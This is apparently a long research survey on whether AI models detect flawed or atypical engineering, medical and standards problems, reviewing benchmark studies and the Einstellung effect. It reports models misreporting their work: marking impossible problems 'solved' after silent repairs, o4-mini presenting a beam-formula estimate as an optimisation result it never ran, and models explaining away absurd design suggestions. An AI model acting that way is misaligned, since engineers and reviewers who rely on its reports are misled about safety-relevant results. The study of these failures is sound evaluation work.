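Eight of the 12 misses are gauge problems, in which the model set aside the gauge reading and solved for a beam that lifts. Three are overloaded beams, all from Opus 5. In two of these, it calculated the moment left after unloading from the collapse load, the largest load the beam can carry, and explained that it had done so. In the third, it took the moments at collapse and subtracted the effect of removing 2.61 times the basic loads, a load the beam never reached. The result, 126.0 kN·m, does not match any state of the beam, so this is the only miss that was not a repair. The last is a shrink fit,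 which Fable 5.1 called loose, returning a grip pressure of zero.

GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 classified these replies, and GPT-6-Astra settled their disagreements. The study also tests all three models, and one of them wrote two of the 12 replies. The finding about repairs has stronger evidence than the raters' labels, because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the answer keys. For example, every answer in the eight gauge replies matches the key for the consistent twin.

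Two gauge problems, each missed by all three models, account for six of the 12 misses. This may be partly because some flaws are easier to repair than others. Removing a gauge reading leaves a complete problem, but a strip that never snaps has no snapping force to calculate, and a disk past its burst speed has no stresses to report. The models rejected the strip and disk problems in all 36 cases. The shrink fit is also easy to repair, yet they rejected it in 17 of 18 cases, so ease of repair cannot be the whole explanation. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes a related behavior on general questions, where models answer the part that makes sense and ignore the part that doesn't.

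### Simpler problems, more misses

Yang and Wang also tested 13 of the models on ordinary single-topic problems, such as a heated column that may buckle or a truss with one member made to the wrong length. Four models solved all 52 valid problems, but none of the 13 rejected all 20 flawed versions. Opus 5.5 came closest with 18, while GPT-6-Astra rejected 16 and Opus 5 only 8.

The seven models that did best on the harder problems missed 13 of the 210 flaws in the harder pairs, and in all 13 cases the reply had examined the flaw. But they missed 43 of 140 in the simpler pairs, and in 25 of those the reply neither checked nor mentioned the flawed premise.

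The simpler and harder sets differ in their flaws as well as their difficulty, so the evidence does not quite show that models stop checking when a problem looks routine. The simpler set includes problems with a missing value and structures that are free to move. A model can fill in a missing value without meeting a contradiction, whereas a proper solution to a problem in the harder set tends to expose the flaw.

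The models could find most of these flaws when told to look. With the full warning, the same seven models rejected 135 of the 140 flawed problems, up from 97, and raised two false alarms on the 140 consistent twins. The gap was wider for Opus 4.8, which found the wrong step planted in a worked solution 21 times out of 21 but rejected 6 of 20 flawed problems when simply asked to solve them. Simply being asked to solve problems is the task in the study closest to ordinary engineering work, where most problems are routine and nobody warns that one of them is wrong.

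### The retest

About a day after the first round, Yang and Wang ran four Claude models on the pairs again. Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed twins, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompt. It still solved 28 consistent twins, compared with 29 before.

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop like that. Each problem is a separate conversation, so random variation should largely average out over 30 problems, and with the earlier average of 87%, a score as low as 12 out of 30 would be extremely rare. Something that affected the whole run had probably changed. But Yang and Wang used the same prompts, model name and software as before, and they could not tell whether Anthropic was serving a different version or whether Opus 5 varies more than three runs had shown. The AI raters did not read the new replies, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 still pointed out the flaws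 in the problems it no longer rejected.

The other models' rejection counts hardly changed. Opus 4.8 went from 7 to 9 and Sonnet 5.5 from 28 to 27. Sonnet 5 rejected none of the 16 flawed twins it received before a usage limit ended its run early, though six of those calls returned no reply.

One of the study's main comparisons did not hold in the retest. In the first round, Opus 5 rejected far more flawed problems than its predecessor, 23 against 7, and the difference remained when Yang and Wang counted only problems that both models could solve. In the second round, the counts were 12 and 9. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 remained, but on fewer problems. A firm that tested Opus 5 only in the first round would have concluded that it rejects about 80% of impossible problems, but the rate was much lower the next day.

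### A status called "flawed"

Alongside the retest, the same four models received the pairs with the "flawed" answer form from the full warning. The form listed five types of defect to choose from (missing data, contradictory data, physically impossible data, a structure that is free to move, and a false premise) and had space for a sentence naming the flaw. It included no instruction to check anything. Each table cell gives the number for "cannot solve" first, then the number for "flawed".

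| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Consistent twins solved | Joint successes (both twins right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The increases in rejection for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are far too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve.

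The models may have noticed the flaws all along but had no suitable answer option. "Flawed" fits much better than "cannot solve" when a model has just solved a problem after dropping a bad gauge reading. This could explain Opus 5's result, if it was still stating the flaws as it had in the first round. It cannot fully explain the result for Opus 4.8, which had not mentioned most of the flaws it failed to reject in the first round but now rejected every one. The list of defects probably served as a checklist that prompted Opus 4.8 to look for them.

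With the new form, three of the four models solved fewer consistent twins. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two sound problems, after rejecting none before. Such rejections do not explain most of the loss, since Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer problems without rejecting any sound ones. Drops of four or five problems could partly be due to chance. They could also mean that looking for defects makes a model calculate less carefully, but the study was not designed to test this.

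An earlier comparison on nine of the pairs suggests that telling models to check the statement works about as well as the new form. Five Claude models together gave 43 rejections out of 45 with the instruction, 43 with only the new form, and 18 with neither. The runs took place at different times, which is a serious weakness given what happened to Opus 5.

### Is a repair a failure?

The 11 repaired answers are plainly failures for a program that reads only the status. Six of the 11 replies mentioned the repair in the structured answer's reason field. The other five mentioned it only in the surrounding text, so a program would miss it even if it read every field.

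An engineer who reads the whole reply is much better off, because Fable 5.1's note identifies the bad reading and the numbers below it are correct for the rest of the problem. Many engineers would be glad to get such a reply from a junior colleague and would find it more helpful than a bare "cannot solve".

In *FlowEdit*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several answers rather than none. Each of the largest sets of conditions that can all hold together gives its own answer, provided it leaves a complete problem. They argue that a good reply should state the conflict and also work out all of these answers, and they trained a small model to do this on mathematical problems. In the beam problem, dropping the gauge gives one answer. Keeping it means dropping another condition, such as one of the loads or the rule that the bed cannot pull,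 and the answer depends on which one is dropped.

Fable 5.1 worked out only the first possibility, which might well be the wrong one on a real site. The gauge reading is a measurement, while the claim that the bed never pulls is an assumption about the ground. If the end of the beam really has gone down by 2.84 mm, an engineer should suspect that assumption, or the loads, at least as much as the gauge, and should find out which is wrong before using any of the numbers. This is easy to miss in a textbook setting, where all the data are presented as equally certain. The most useful reply would give the lift-off solution as provisional and ask whether anyone had checked the gauge.

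Repairing the problem is harder to excuse for the overloaded beams than for the shrink fit. A repaired shrink-fit answer does no harm to anyone who reads the numbers, because the engineer can see from a grip pressure of zero that the disk is loose. An engineer with an overloaded beam most needs to know that it will collapse before it reaches the stated load. Opus 5 instead gave the moment left by a smaller load, −23.8 kN·m in one case, and marked the problem "solved". It explained the collapse only in the reason field, which is an odd place for such an important warning.

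The answer form required a model that chose "cannot solve" or "flawed" to leave all its answers blank, so the model could not reject the problem as stated and also give numbers for a corrected version. A form that allowed both would serve the program and the engineer, and it would show whether models like Fable 5.1 mark such problems "solved" only because they have no other way to submit their work.

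## Do models fall back on familiar solutions when a task departs from them?

A careful solver will find the contradiction in a flawed mechanics problem, but someone who applies a familiar method to a case that needs a different one may see no such obvious sign of error. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since the 1940s and call it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. It occurs when a solution that comes to mind quickly keeps a person from finding a better one, or any at all. Several research groups have looked for the effect in language models, mostly in arithmetic, programming and medicine. The evidence from engineering is less direct, because researchers there usually record that a design failed and then try to work out why.

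### Water jars and chess

Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of people falling back on familiar solutions in 1942. He asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars of known size. The same method solved every practice problem: fill jar B, then pour from it once into jar A and twice into jar C. Later problems looked the same, but some had a shorter solution, and the method failed on one of them.

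| Problem | A | B | C | Wanted | Recipe (B − A − 2C) | Short way (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18, wrong |
| Both ways work | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recipe fails | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42, wrong | 25 |

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, recount an experiment in which many people, after five practice problems, said the last kind of problem was impossible to solve. A control group that had skipped the practice solved it easily, which shows that the problem was hard only for people who had just learned a method from the practice problems.

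A familiar solution can keep expert chess players from finding a better one. In experiments by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, summarised by Sheridan and Reingold, strong players looked for the fastest win in a position that had a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. They found only the five-move checkmate. Other experts, who saw a version without the familiar checkmate, found the three-move one. The players who missed it said they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. In a related experiment, players performed only as well as people three standard deviations weaker when a familiar solution was present.

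Sheridan and Reingold then tested whether it matters how bad the familiar move is. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices four test positions, hidden among eight others, with up to three minutes for each. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 experts and 8 novices chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The evidence for this contrast is thin because only one position had a good familiar move. The contrast makes sense, though, because a player can expose a blunder by checking the opponent's reply, but the same check shows no obvious problem with a move that is merely second best.

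Euler's formula can fail in both ways. For the steel column with λ = 40, it gives five times the yield stress, an error that anyone who compares the two numbers will see. For a column with λ = 95, it gives about 230 MPa, which looks fine because it is below yield, but the US code gives about 159 MPa. If engineers are like chess players, the λ = 95 column is more likely to mislead them.

### How experts notice a poor fit

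Experts do have an advantage in finding relevant information. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which chess experts looked at the pieces relevant to the best move more often than intermediate players did. The difference appeared within the first five places they looked.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied the same skill outside the laboratory by interviewing 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions made during difficult incidents. In most of these decisions, the commanders recognised the kind of fire and knew from that what to do and what to expect next, without comparing options. In Klein's account, experts sense that a situation does not fit when one of these expectations fails and they begin to doubt that they have recognised the situation correctly.

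Klein's best-known example is a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire in a small house. The fire did not die down as it should have, and the living room was too hot for a kitchen fire, and too quiet. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement the lieutenant had not known about.

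The story explains the mechanism well but can't show how reliable it is. People remember the hunches that saved them, and Klein had no count of the times a commander felt uneasy and withdrew from an ordinary fire. The mechanics tests pair flawed problems with consistent versions, but Klein's interviews have no equivalent of the consistent versions.

### Engineering designs that fail

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and circuits. Simulations and other test programs check each design, so a design that doesn't work fails even if the explanation is plausible. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3, passed about 34% of the time.

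The researchers then labelled the errors in the failed answers of three models. One label, "prior knowledge overreliance", means that a model applied memorised patterns or textbook solutions without adapting them to the task. It made up 18.8% of the labels for o4-mini, 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints together made up more than half of each model's labels. A failed answer could receive several labels, so these are shares of labels, not of tasks. The percentages fit 12 of 114 labels for Claude and 18 of 113 for Gemini, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

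One of the published failures is a clear example of what the label means. A rectangular block 6 units long and 1 unit high rests on its two lower corners and carries a downward force of 5 on its top edge, 2 units from the left end. The model has to remove three quarters of the material while keeping the block as stiff as possible. Engineers do this with topology optimisation, in which a program divides the block into small elements (about 8,000 here) and shifts material step by step to where it adds the most stiffness. The model must report the best design's compliance, which for a single force is the force times the distance the loaded point moves.

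o4-mini treated the solid block as a textbook beam with the load at a = 2 and b = 4 from the ends:

deflection = F a² b² / (3 E I L) = 5 × 2² × 4² / (3 × 70,000 × 0.0833 × 6) ≈ 0.00305

compliance ≈ 5 × 0.00305 ≈ 0.0153

It then assumed that a quarter of the material would give a quarter of the stiffness, divided by 0.25, and reported 0.061 as the result of the optimisation.

But stiffness depends on where the material is. A beam's bending stiffness grows with the cube of its height, so a solid bar a quarter as high keeps only (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, of the original stiffness. Splitting the same material into two thin layers along the top and bottom edges, with something light holding them together, keeps up to 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. The task is to find a good arrangement, and o4-mini's shortcut leaves that out.

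o4-mini identified topology optimisation as the goal in its summary, so it did notice what the task required. It may have used the beam formula because it had nothing better, since a model answering only in text can hardly run an optimisation over 8,000 elements. Its fault was to present the estimate as the result of a calculation it had not done.

The other published examples of overreliance are of mixed quality. In a circuit task, the prompt included a five-transistor template and warned that its structure was wrong for the job. o4-mini produced eight transistors where the design needed about twenty, which looks like real overreliance on the template. In a control task, Guo and colleagues fault o4-mini for dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, which they believe changes the controller's gain, but it doesn't. In a robot task, they label the model overreliant for adding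 0.28 N of air drag to a climbing force of about 28 N. The percentages are only rough because they include labels like these.

Models often recovered when a simulation showed them that a design had failed. o3 reached a pass rate of almost 60% on a subset of the tasks after ten rounds of feedback. Similarly, the chess players avoided the familiar move when they could see that it lost.

EngiBench, the problem set by Zhou and colleagues, includes versions of its problems with new numbers and a slightly different setting. On multi-step problems, these changes lowered accuracy by 11.4% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and by 9.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano, but by only 1.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The core of each problem stays the same, so the original method still works. A drop therefore suggests that a model had memorised some problems or is sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show whether the model would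 notice that a method had stopped working. Testing that would require changes that make the original method fail, such as shortening a column until Euler's formula no longer applies.

The versions in which Zhou and colleagues reduced the engineering problems to pure mathematics are more relevant. Most models scored highest on these. Setting up the right equations from a description was evidently harder for the models than solving them, and engineers choose their method while setting up the equations.

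EngiBench also has 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions. Human solutions, which came from prize-winning teams and top students, averaged 8.74 points, while the best models scored about 7. An average engineer might not have beaten the models. The models were weakest at handling uncertainty and at domain-specific reasoning, which includes knowing when an approximation is valid. But the graders didn't score that last skill separately, so the results don't show how good the models are at it.

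Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*. They wrote more than 100 questions about production plants and product design. Some of the design questions contained an absurd suggestion that the models had to object to, such as using a motor far too powerful for its job. A full and correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The researchers asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer, reasoning that engineers need reliability.

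GPT-4o averaged 0.88 at explaining the reasons for a design, but only 0.38 at recognising absurdities. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.25 on absurdities, and a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63. The models tended to expand the use case until an absurd suggestion seemed to make sense, instead of rejecting it. This resembles the repairs in the mechanics tests, except that here the models didn't mention a problem first. The 20 design questions cover five categories, so each score is probably based on about four questions, and one better answer could raise it by 0.25.

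Newer models have since replaced all of these. *EngiWorld* (2026) and *SimuVerity* (2026) are more up to date and test agents, which are models that operate software over many steps. *EngiWorld* gives 306 tasks from six engineering fields to seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *SimuVerity* has agents build simulations for 101 tasks in Simulink, a program engineers use to model control systems and machines, and checks whether they meet engineering requirements, not just whether they run. These are better tests of whether an agent can do engineering work. But an agent can fail for many reasons, so a success rate alone doesn't show whether it fell back on a familiar design.

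### Habits that come from the prompt

Luchins got people into a habit and then tested them on a problem that didn't suit it. Researchers can do the same to a language model by putting examples in its prompt.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with arithmetic problems. A "complex" problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? requires adding the left side and subtracting 3. A "shortcut" problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? can be solved by cancelling the sevens and adding 5 and 9. Three older models attempted six problems of each kind, with or without seeing the other kind first. If complex problems create a mental set, a model that has just seen them should keep using the long method on shortcut problems.

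The models' correct answers took one step when they answered directly and three when the prompt told them to reason step by step, regardless of which problems came first. The paper interprets the extra steps as a sign of a mental set, but a model that writes out steps when asked to is only following the instruction.

The design could not have shown much in any case. Both methods give the right answer, so a model can score just as well with the long one, and with six problems of each type, a single answer changes a score by 17 percentage points. The published answer key is also wrong for three of the 12 problems. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, for example, it gives 15 instead of 19. If the researchers graded with that key, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 0.83 on the complex problems and 0.66 on the shortcut problems. GPT-4o got exactly these scores when it reasoned step by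 step. The paper's finding that some models do better on the complex problems may therefore come from errors in the key.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a much stronger effect. Three models attempted each of five programming problems 50 times. Without any hint, Claude 4.6 never produced the solution the researchers had in mind. After five earlier turns of conversation had steered it towards that solution, Claude produced it in all 50 attempts on three of the problems, and in 43 and 20 attempts on the other two. GPT-4.1 followed the earlier turns on only one problem, and they had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

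Repeating a solution is not necessarily a mistake. One of the supplied solutions only replaces one kind of loop with another, and a model might reasonably treat it as the user's preference. But earlier turns can also do harm, as in a test of spatial reasoning where GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from about 46% to 17% after two turns that contained errors.

These results are most worrying for an engineer in the middle of a long project. Someone who has a model check twenty slender columns in one conversation and then sends it a short one is roughly repeating Luchins's experiment. To run it properly, a researcher could also give the same model the same short column in a fresh conversation as a control.

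### Medical cases with one change

Doctors also match cases to familiar patterns, and some of the most careful tests of the Einstellung effect in models come from medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions that suggest a familiar answer but include a fact that rules it out. In one, a patient on blood thinners has no brain, so the familiar answer, bleeding in the brain, is impossible. About half of the questions included the option of seeking more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. For 20 of the questions, most of the physicians chose a wrong answer. The models date from around 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

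*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,383 pairs of medical cases, much like the twins in the mechanics tests. Each pair consists of an ordinary case and a copy in which a few decisive symptoms point to a different disease. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the ordinary case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the altered one. This rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

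GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the ordinary case in about 54 of every 100 pairs. In the altered versions of those 54 cases, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, found the new one in 16 and named another disease in 10.

The 52% rate of keeping the old diagnosis is weak evidence of fixation, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely in the source data. A model choosing between them at random would also keep the old diagnosis about half the time. The split between 28 and 16 is better evidence, because random choice would have divided those cases roughly evenly. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the changed symptoms altogether. In the rest, it mentioned them but gave them too little weight or explained them away.

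Like the short-column problem, the altered cases have a right answer and contain no contradiction. But the task makes clear that the model must choose a diagnosis, and the text includes the decisive symptoms, whereas an engineer's question may not mention the yield stress.

### Is a human ability missing?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models lack an ability people use whenever they face something new. He is mainly concerned with whether AI systems can apply human values in new situations, but his argument also covers practical problems. In his account, a person first notices that a situation is new in a way that matters, then picks out the relevant features and concepts, and finally weighs them to reach a verdict.

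Armstrong accepts that models are good at weighing considerations, but argues that they weigh whatever the description gives them, so a description that omits the central feature leads them to the wrong verdict. People keep checking whether the description fits the case as they reason, and may stop to question its wording. According to Armstrong, who draws on Klein, they do much of this without putting it into words, so a model can't learn it from text alone. On this view, developers compensate with more training data and with software that keeps the model within familiar tasks.

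Some of the mechanics results fit this account. Claude Opus 4.8 could always find a wrong step when told there was one, but it rarely objected to a flawed problem when simply asked to solve it.

Armstrong's own example, a short story given to Claude Fable 5, is much weaker. In the story, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. The story alludes to Diogenes, who reportedly held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. Claude sided with the second listener. It mentioned Diogenes and suggested that a plucked bird would have made a better argument, but it never considered that the small, pale fellow might be a plucked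 bird.

This anecdote covers one prompt and one model. Armstrong admits that the word "fellow" is misleading, and most people would probably picture a human too. Without human readers for comparison, the anecdote can't show that people have an ability that Claude lacks. It also has no matching story in which the character is human, so a model that suspected a chicken in every story about a small, pale person would pass Armstrong's test without being able to tell the two cases apart.

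One reply is that anyone watching the scene would see at once that the fellow was a chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Armstrong answers that a program describing scenes to the model would solve this case and then fail on another. Another reply is that human brains are also neural networks, so whatever they do in new situations can't be magic. A more moderate critic agrees that models generalise less well than people but thinks many people exaggerate the gap. This critic would rather judge models by household robots than by most benchmarks, because people constantly put such robots in situations that their training did not cover.

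In the same exchange, Armstrong said that once somebody turns a weakness into a benchmark, developers can usually train models to overcome it. The moderate critic tended to agree. Armstrong sees this as part of the problem, because each fix removes one weakness and the next new situation exposes another. An optimist can interpret the same history as models getting steadily closer to good enough. Armstrong concedes that the evidence fits both views, which is a good reason not to accept either yet.

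Better scores on existing tests won't show whether models have become better in general at noticing when a familiar solution doesn't apply. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected far more of the impossible mechanics problems than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic may have trained it on similar problems.

A more decisive test would use kinds of atypical case that developers had not trained the model to notice. Researchers could train a model to notice short columns and missing end conditions, then test it on thin-walled columns and T-shaped sections, with ordinary columns mixed in to check for false alarms. If Armstrong is right, the training should help with the kinds of case it covered and do little for the others. If models can acquire a general habit of checking, they should improve on both, and each new generation should do better on cases that researchers wrote after its release.

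Engineers should take the same test from the same written descriptions. If they miss the same cases as the models, the descriptions may be at fault, and a model that could inspect the column or ask about it might do much better.

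## Can models tell whether a standard applies to an unusual product?

A standard normally opens with a scope clause that states which products it covers and which it leaves out, whereas a formula's conditions can be hard to find in a textbook. Having the conditions in writing may make it easier for a model to check an unusual product than to notice a short column. However, the product description may omit the deciding fact, and some conditions are missing from the clause because they are assumptions about who will use the product. Two studies come close to testing whether models can make this check, but both mostly measure how well a system handles ordinary medical devices.

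### What a scope clause leaves out

ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing harm from faulty electrical and electronic (E/E) systems in road vehicles. The current edition covers only systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2018). It also excludes "unique E/E systems in special vehicles" and gives systems designed for drivers with disabilities as the example.

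Scope can change between editions. The first edition, as published by BSI, the British standards body, covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second added requirements for trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles (ISO, 2018). A model trained mostly on older texts could therefore wrongly exclude a bus. The exclusion for special vehicles has remained so far. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition's Part 8 on 14 October 2026. The draft's catalogue entry still contains the exclusion (ISO, 2026), although such entries can carry over old text.

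The clause also exempts systems from an edition if they were already in development when it appeared. It covers fire, heat and electric shock only if a malfunctioning electronic system directly causes them. A seat fire is in scope if a stuck heater controller causes it, but not if a dropped cigarette does. The standard leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing in it has failed. If a camera works as designed but can't pick out a pedestrian at dusk, the engineer needs a different standard, ISO 21448.

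A good answer needs more than yes or no when a workshop has fitted a production van with joystick steering for a driver who cannot grip a wheel. The exclusion applies to the unique system, not the whole vehicle, so the joystick is out of scope while the van's factory-fitted brake electronics stay in. Even the joystick's status depends on what "unique" means, which the clause doesn't define. A joystick built for one customer is clearly unique, but a supplier who sells thousands of identical hand-control kits could argue that they are a series product. The joystick and the brake electronics also have to work together, and Part 8 has requirements for connecting an out-of-scope application to a system that follows the standard.

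### Ratings that depend on the driver

Suppose an engineer overlooks the exclusion and starts the standard's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The engineer lists the ways the system can malfunction, combines them with driving situations, and rates each resulting event on three scales: severity of injury (S1 to S3); exposure, or how common the situation is (E1 to E4); and controllability, or how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development requirements are. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

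A fault that pulls a car sideways at motorway speed could kill, and motorway driving is common, so the fault might be rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If nearly every driver can correct the pull, controllability is C1, the ratings add up to 8 and the result is ASIL B. If many drivers can't, controllability is C3 and the result is ASIL D.

The controllability rating depends on who is driving. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes controllability as the ability of an average driver in suitable condition, with standard training, to avoid the harm. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, give an example of the evidence for such a rating. They were developing electric motors that sit inside a car's wheels, and a fault in one makes the car turn slightly by itself. In one recorded test, the driver began to correct the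 steering about 0.2 seconds after the fault and had finished by about 0.5 seconds. Reaction times over 89 trial runs were consistent with a reflex, which Ellims and Monkhouse attribute to experience, since drivers already correct for gusts of wind without thinking. Where drivers have no such learned response, a second or more can pass before they do anything useful. Reaction times for braking, for example, range from 0.32 seconds to more than 4.

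All of this evidence comes from people using a steering wheel. The driver with the joystick may react more slowly, or faster after years of practice, but these trials can't show which. The C1 rating is therefore unsupported, though not necessarily too low. The severity rating is also less well supported if the driver sits in a wheelchair, because accident statistics mostly describe people in factory-fitted seats. The exposure rating carries over better because it depends mainly on roads and traffic.

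*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* recommends cautiously assuming the worst for self-driving cars, whose controllability rating generally rises to C3, the worst level, because the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) goes further and proposes assessing the vehicle's ability to fall back to a safe state and other people's ability to predict what it will do, instead of the driver's reaction.

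Rating the joystick C3 makes the ASIL safe, but the rest of the analysis can still be wrong. Ellims and Monkhouse argue that if engineers set the wrong safety goals, it doesn't matter whether the ASIL is right. If an engineer plans for the van's electronics to shut down after a fault and leave the driver to steer by hand, the plan fails a driver who needs the joystick, whatever the ASIL.

A model asked for the joystick's ASIL can add the ratings 3, 4 and 3 and answer "ASIL D", and a cautious engineer might give the same level. The model shows that it recognizes the case as unusual only if it also points out that the standard doesn't address the joystick, or that nobody has evidence for the controllability rating. A test that compares only the final levels can't detect this recognition, no matter how accurate models are on ordinary cars.

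### Matching devices to standards

Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, built a system to decide which standards apply to a medical device. Its database holds more than 3,900 entries from China and the United States. A user describes a device in ordinary language, and the system converts the description and each standard's scope into numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the five standards that match most closely. An OpenAI model labels each of the five "mandatory", "recommended" or "not applicable" and gives a reason. The paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as this model, both now old.

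The researchers tested the system on 105 real devices for which experts had labelled the standards.

| Method | A right standard among the top five | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87% | 71% |
| Similarity search alone | 69% | 31% |
| Keyword matching | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 without the database | 18% | 14% |

The 73% accuracy reported in the abstract is the share of devices for which the system labelled at least one standard correctly. These figures imply that the search found no right standard for about 14 of the 105 devices. For about as many others, the search found a right standard but the model labelled none correctly. GPT-3.5's low score on its own is weak evidence about its judgement, because it had to recall standards by their identification numbers.

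The figures may also be too high. Han and colleagues mention a fallback routine that uses the experts' labels during evaluation, "for consistency tests". They don't explain how often it ran or whether it affected the scores.

The paper omits the most important number for the question of scope, a separate accuracy figure for "not applicable". The experts mainly annotated the standards that apply to each device, so a system that never rejected a standard might still have scored well.

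Three features of the design make it hard for the model to reject standards that don't apply. The search always returns five standards, even for a device that no standard covers. It also matches text by meaning, and an exclusion is similar in meaning to what it excludes. A clause that rules out systems for drivers with disabilities closely matches a description of joystick steering, so the search is likely to pick that standard, and the model then has to notice that the clause is an exclusion. Finally, some records don't list any exclusions. In one published example, the scope is a single sentence stating that the standard belongs to a certain field and contains performance or safety requirements.

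The third feature is a rule in the prompt that the model should look for words such as "shall" and "must" as signs that a standard is mandatory. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement as binding on products within the scope, but it doesn't indicate whether a given product is within the scope. The word appears in standards for bicycles as well as for blood pressure monitors.

Han and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors by hand. Many came from vague descriptions such as "monitoring device". When a standard's scope was vague, the model tended to label an irrelevant standard "recommended", as one would expect from a model that tends not to reject standards. In other cases the standard was missing from the database or had a slightly different name. For a wearable thermometer, the system chose a general safety standard and overlooked the specific one for electronic thermometers,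 whose scope did not mention "wearable" or "Bluetooth". The unusual features led the system to miss a standard that did apply, which is the reverse of the problem with the joystick.

A case study on vacuum blood-collection tubes shows another risk. For the United States, the search returned rules for glucose tests. The system correctly reported that these did not cover the tube and that it had matched no specific requirement. Han and colleagues then treated this as a real gap in US regulation and suggested that the tubes may fall into the lowest risk class. But US regulations list vacuum sample tubes among blood collection devices, under 21 CFR 862.1675, and put them in the middle risk class. When a model finds no applicable standard, both the model and its readers have to distinguish between a standard that does not exist and one that the search missed.

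### Good reasons for the wrong class

A medical device needs a risk class, from I (low) to III (high), before anyone chooses detailed standards for it. In a second study, *AI for Regulatory Affairs* (2025), Han, Ceross and Bergmann used China's national device register to compare ways of predicting the class from a device's description. They trained conventional classifiers on 42,000 devices. They also tested two small language models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 descriptions without training them for the task.

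Both language models chose the right class about 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three classes. Conventional classifiers did much better. One reached 86%, which is consistent with its results by class. The best reportedly reached 88%, but its highest published accuracy on any class was 83%, and overall accuracy can't exceed that because it is a weighted average of the class accuracies. Much of the gap between the language models and the conventional classifiers probably comes from training, because the conventional classifiers had seen tens of thousands of labelled examples and the language models none.

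The language models could at least explain their choices, but a convincing explanation could also hide an error. In one published example, a model put a Class III device in Class II and gave a fluent, plausible justification. In China, Class III typically includes life-supporting devices and high-risk implants, so a reviewer who judged the answer by its reasoning would have let a high-risk device through with too little scrutiny. Han and colleagues attribute such errors to general training text, from which a model doesn't reliably learn one country's legal definitions. But this is a single example, and they don't report how often wrong answers came with convincing reasons.

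The prompt allowed only Class I, Class II or Class III as a reply, so a model could not report that a detail was missing or that the product was unlike anything in the classification rules. The results therefore measure classification but not abstention.

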